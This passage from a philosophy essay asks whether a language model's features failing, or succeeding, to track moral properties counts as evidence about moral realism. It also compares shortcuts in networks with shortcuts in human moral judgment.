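The first row uses the failure rate from the ImageNet census. If networks missed moral properties that rarely, a single failure to detect them would be strong evidence against realism. Such a failure is weaker evidence the more often networks miss things that exist, so a high general failure rate weakens the anti-realist's argument as well as the realist's.

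The lower rows are probably closer to the truth for moral features, since a network can usually predict moral labels without representing what makes an act wrong. The last row fits non-naturalists who think moral properties cause nothing. No feature could causally track such a property, so a feature's failure to do so is no evidence against their view. By the same reasoning, they cannot use a feature's predictive success as evidence for it.

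Several failures would be stronger evidence than one. At a failure rate of 90%, ten independent failures would lower the chance that wrongness exists from 50% to about 26%. But features in models trained on similar text are far from independent, and ten that rely on the same unpleasant words may provide little more evidence than one.

Harman's claim that attitudes explain everything that needs explaining gives anti-realists a better argument than the failure rate does. Harman's argument would apply just as well to a network that predicted every human verdict perfectly.

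### Shortcuts in human moral judgment

Realists may reply that human moral intuition could rest on shortcuts too. The order in which people read a set of cases can affect their verdicts, even among professional philosophers. More broadly, J. L. Mackie pointed out that moral beliefs tend to vary by culture, which suggests that people absorb them from those around them. Richard Joyce and Sharon Street argue that evolution shaped our moral beliefs and would have favoured those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. If shortcuts are a reason to distrust a network's moral features, they seem to be a reason to distrust our own moral judgments as well.

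The comparison is fair, but it does not help the argument from networks to realism, because it lowers our confidence in human judgment without raising our confidence in the network. A network that learned from people's verdicts will also pick up whatever shortcuts produced them, and may add some of its own, so its agreement with people is not independent evidence that their verdicts are correct.

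People can correct themselves in some ways. Someone who learns that the order of the cases changed their verdict can reconsider it, and most people would agree that order should not matter. Language models can do some of this too, so people and models differ in degree. But for both, the correction relies on other moral judgments, which may have shortcuts of their own.

Networks may be more useful for finding these shortcuts than for proving realism. If a feature that responded only to unpleasant wording predicted people's verdicts on new cases, researchers could rewrite the cases in neutral language and ask people again. If the verdicts changed, those people would learn that the wording had influenced them and could decide whether to keep their original judgment. Realists and anti-realists could both accept that result.
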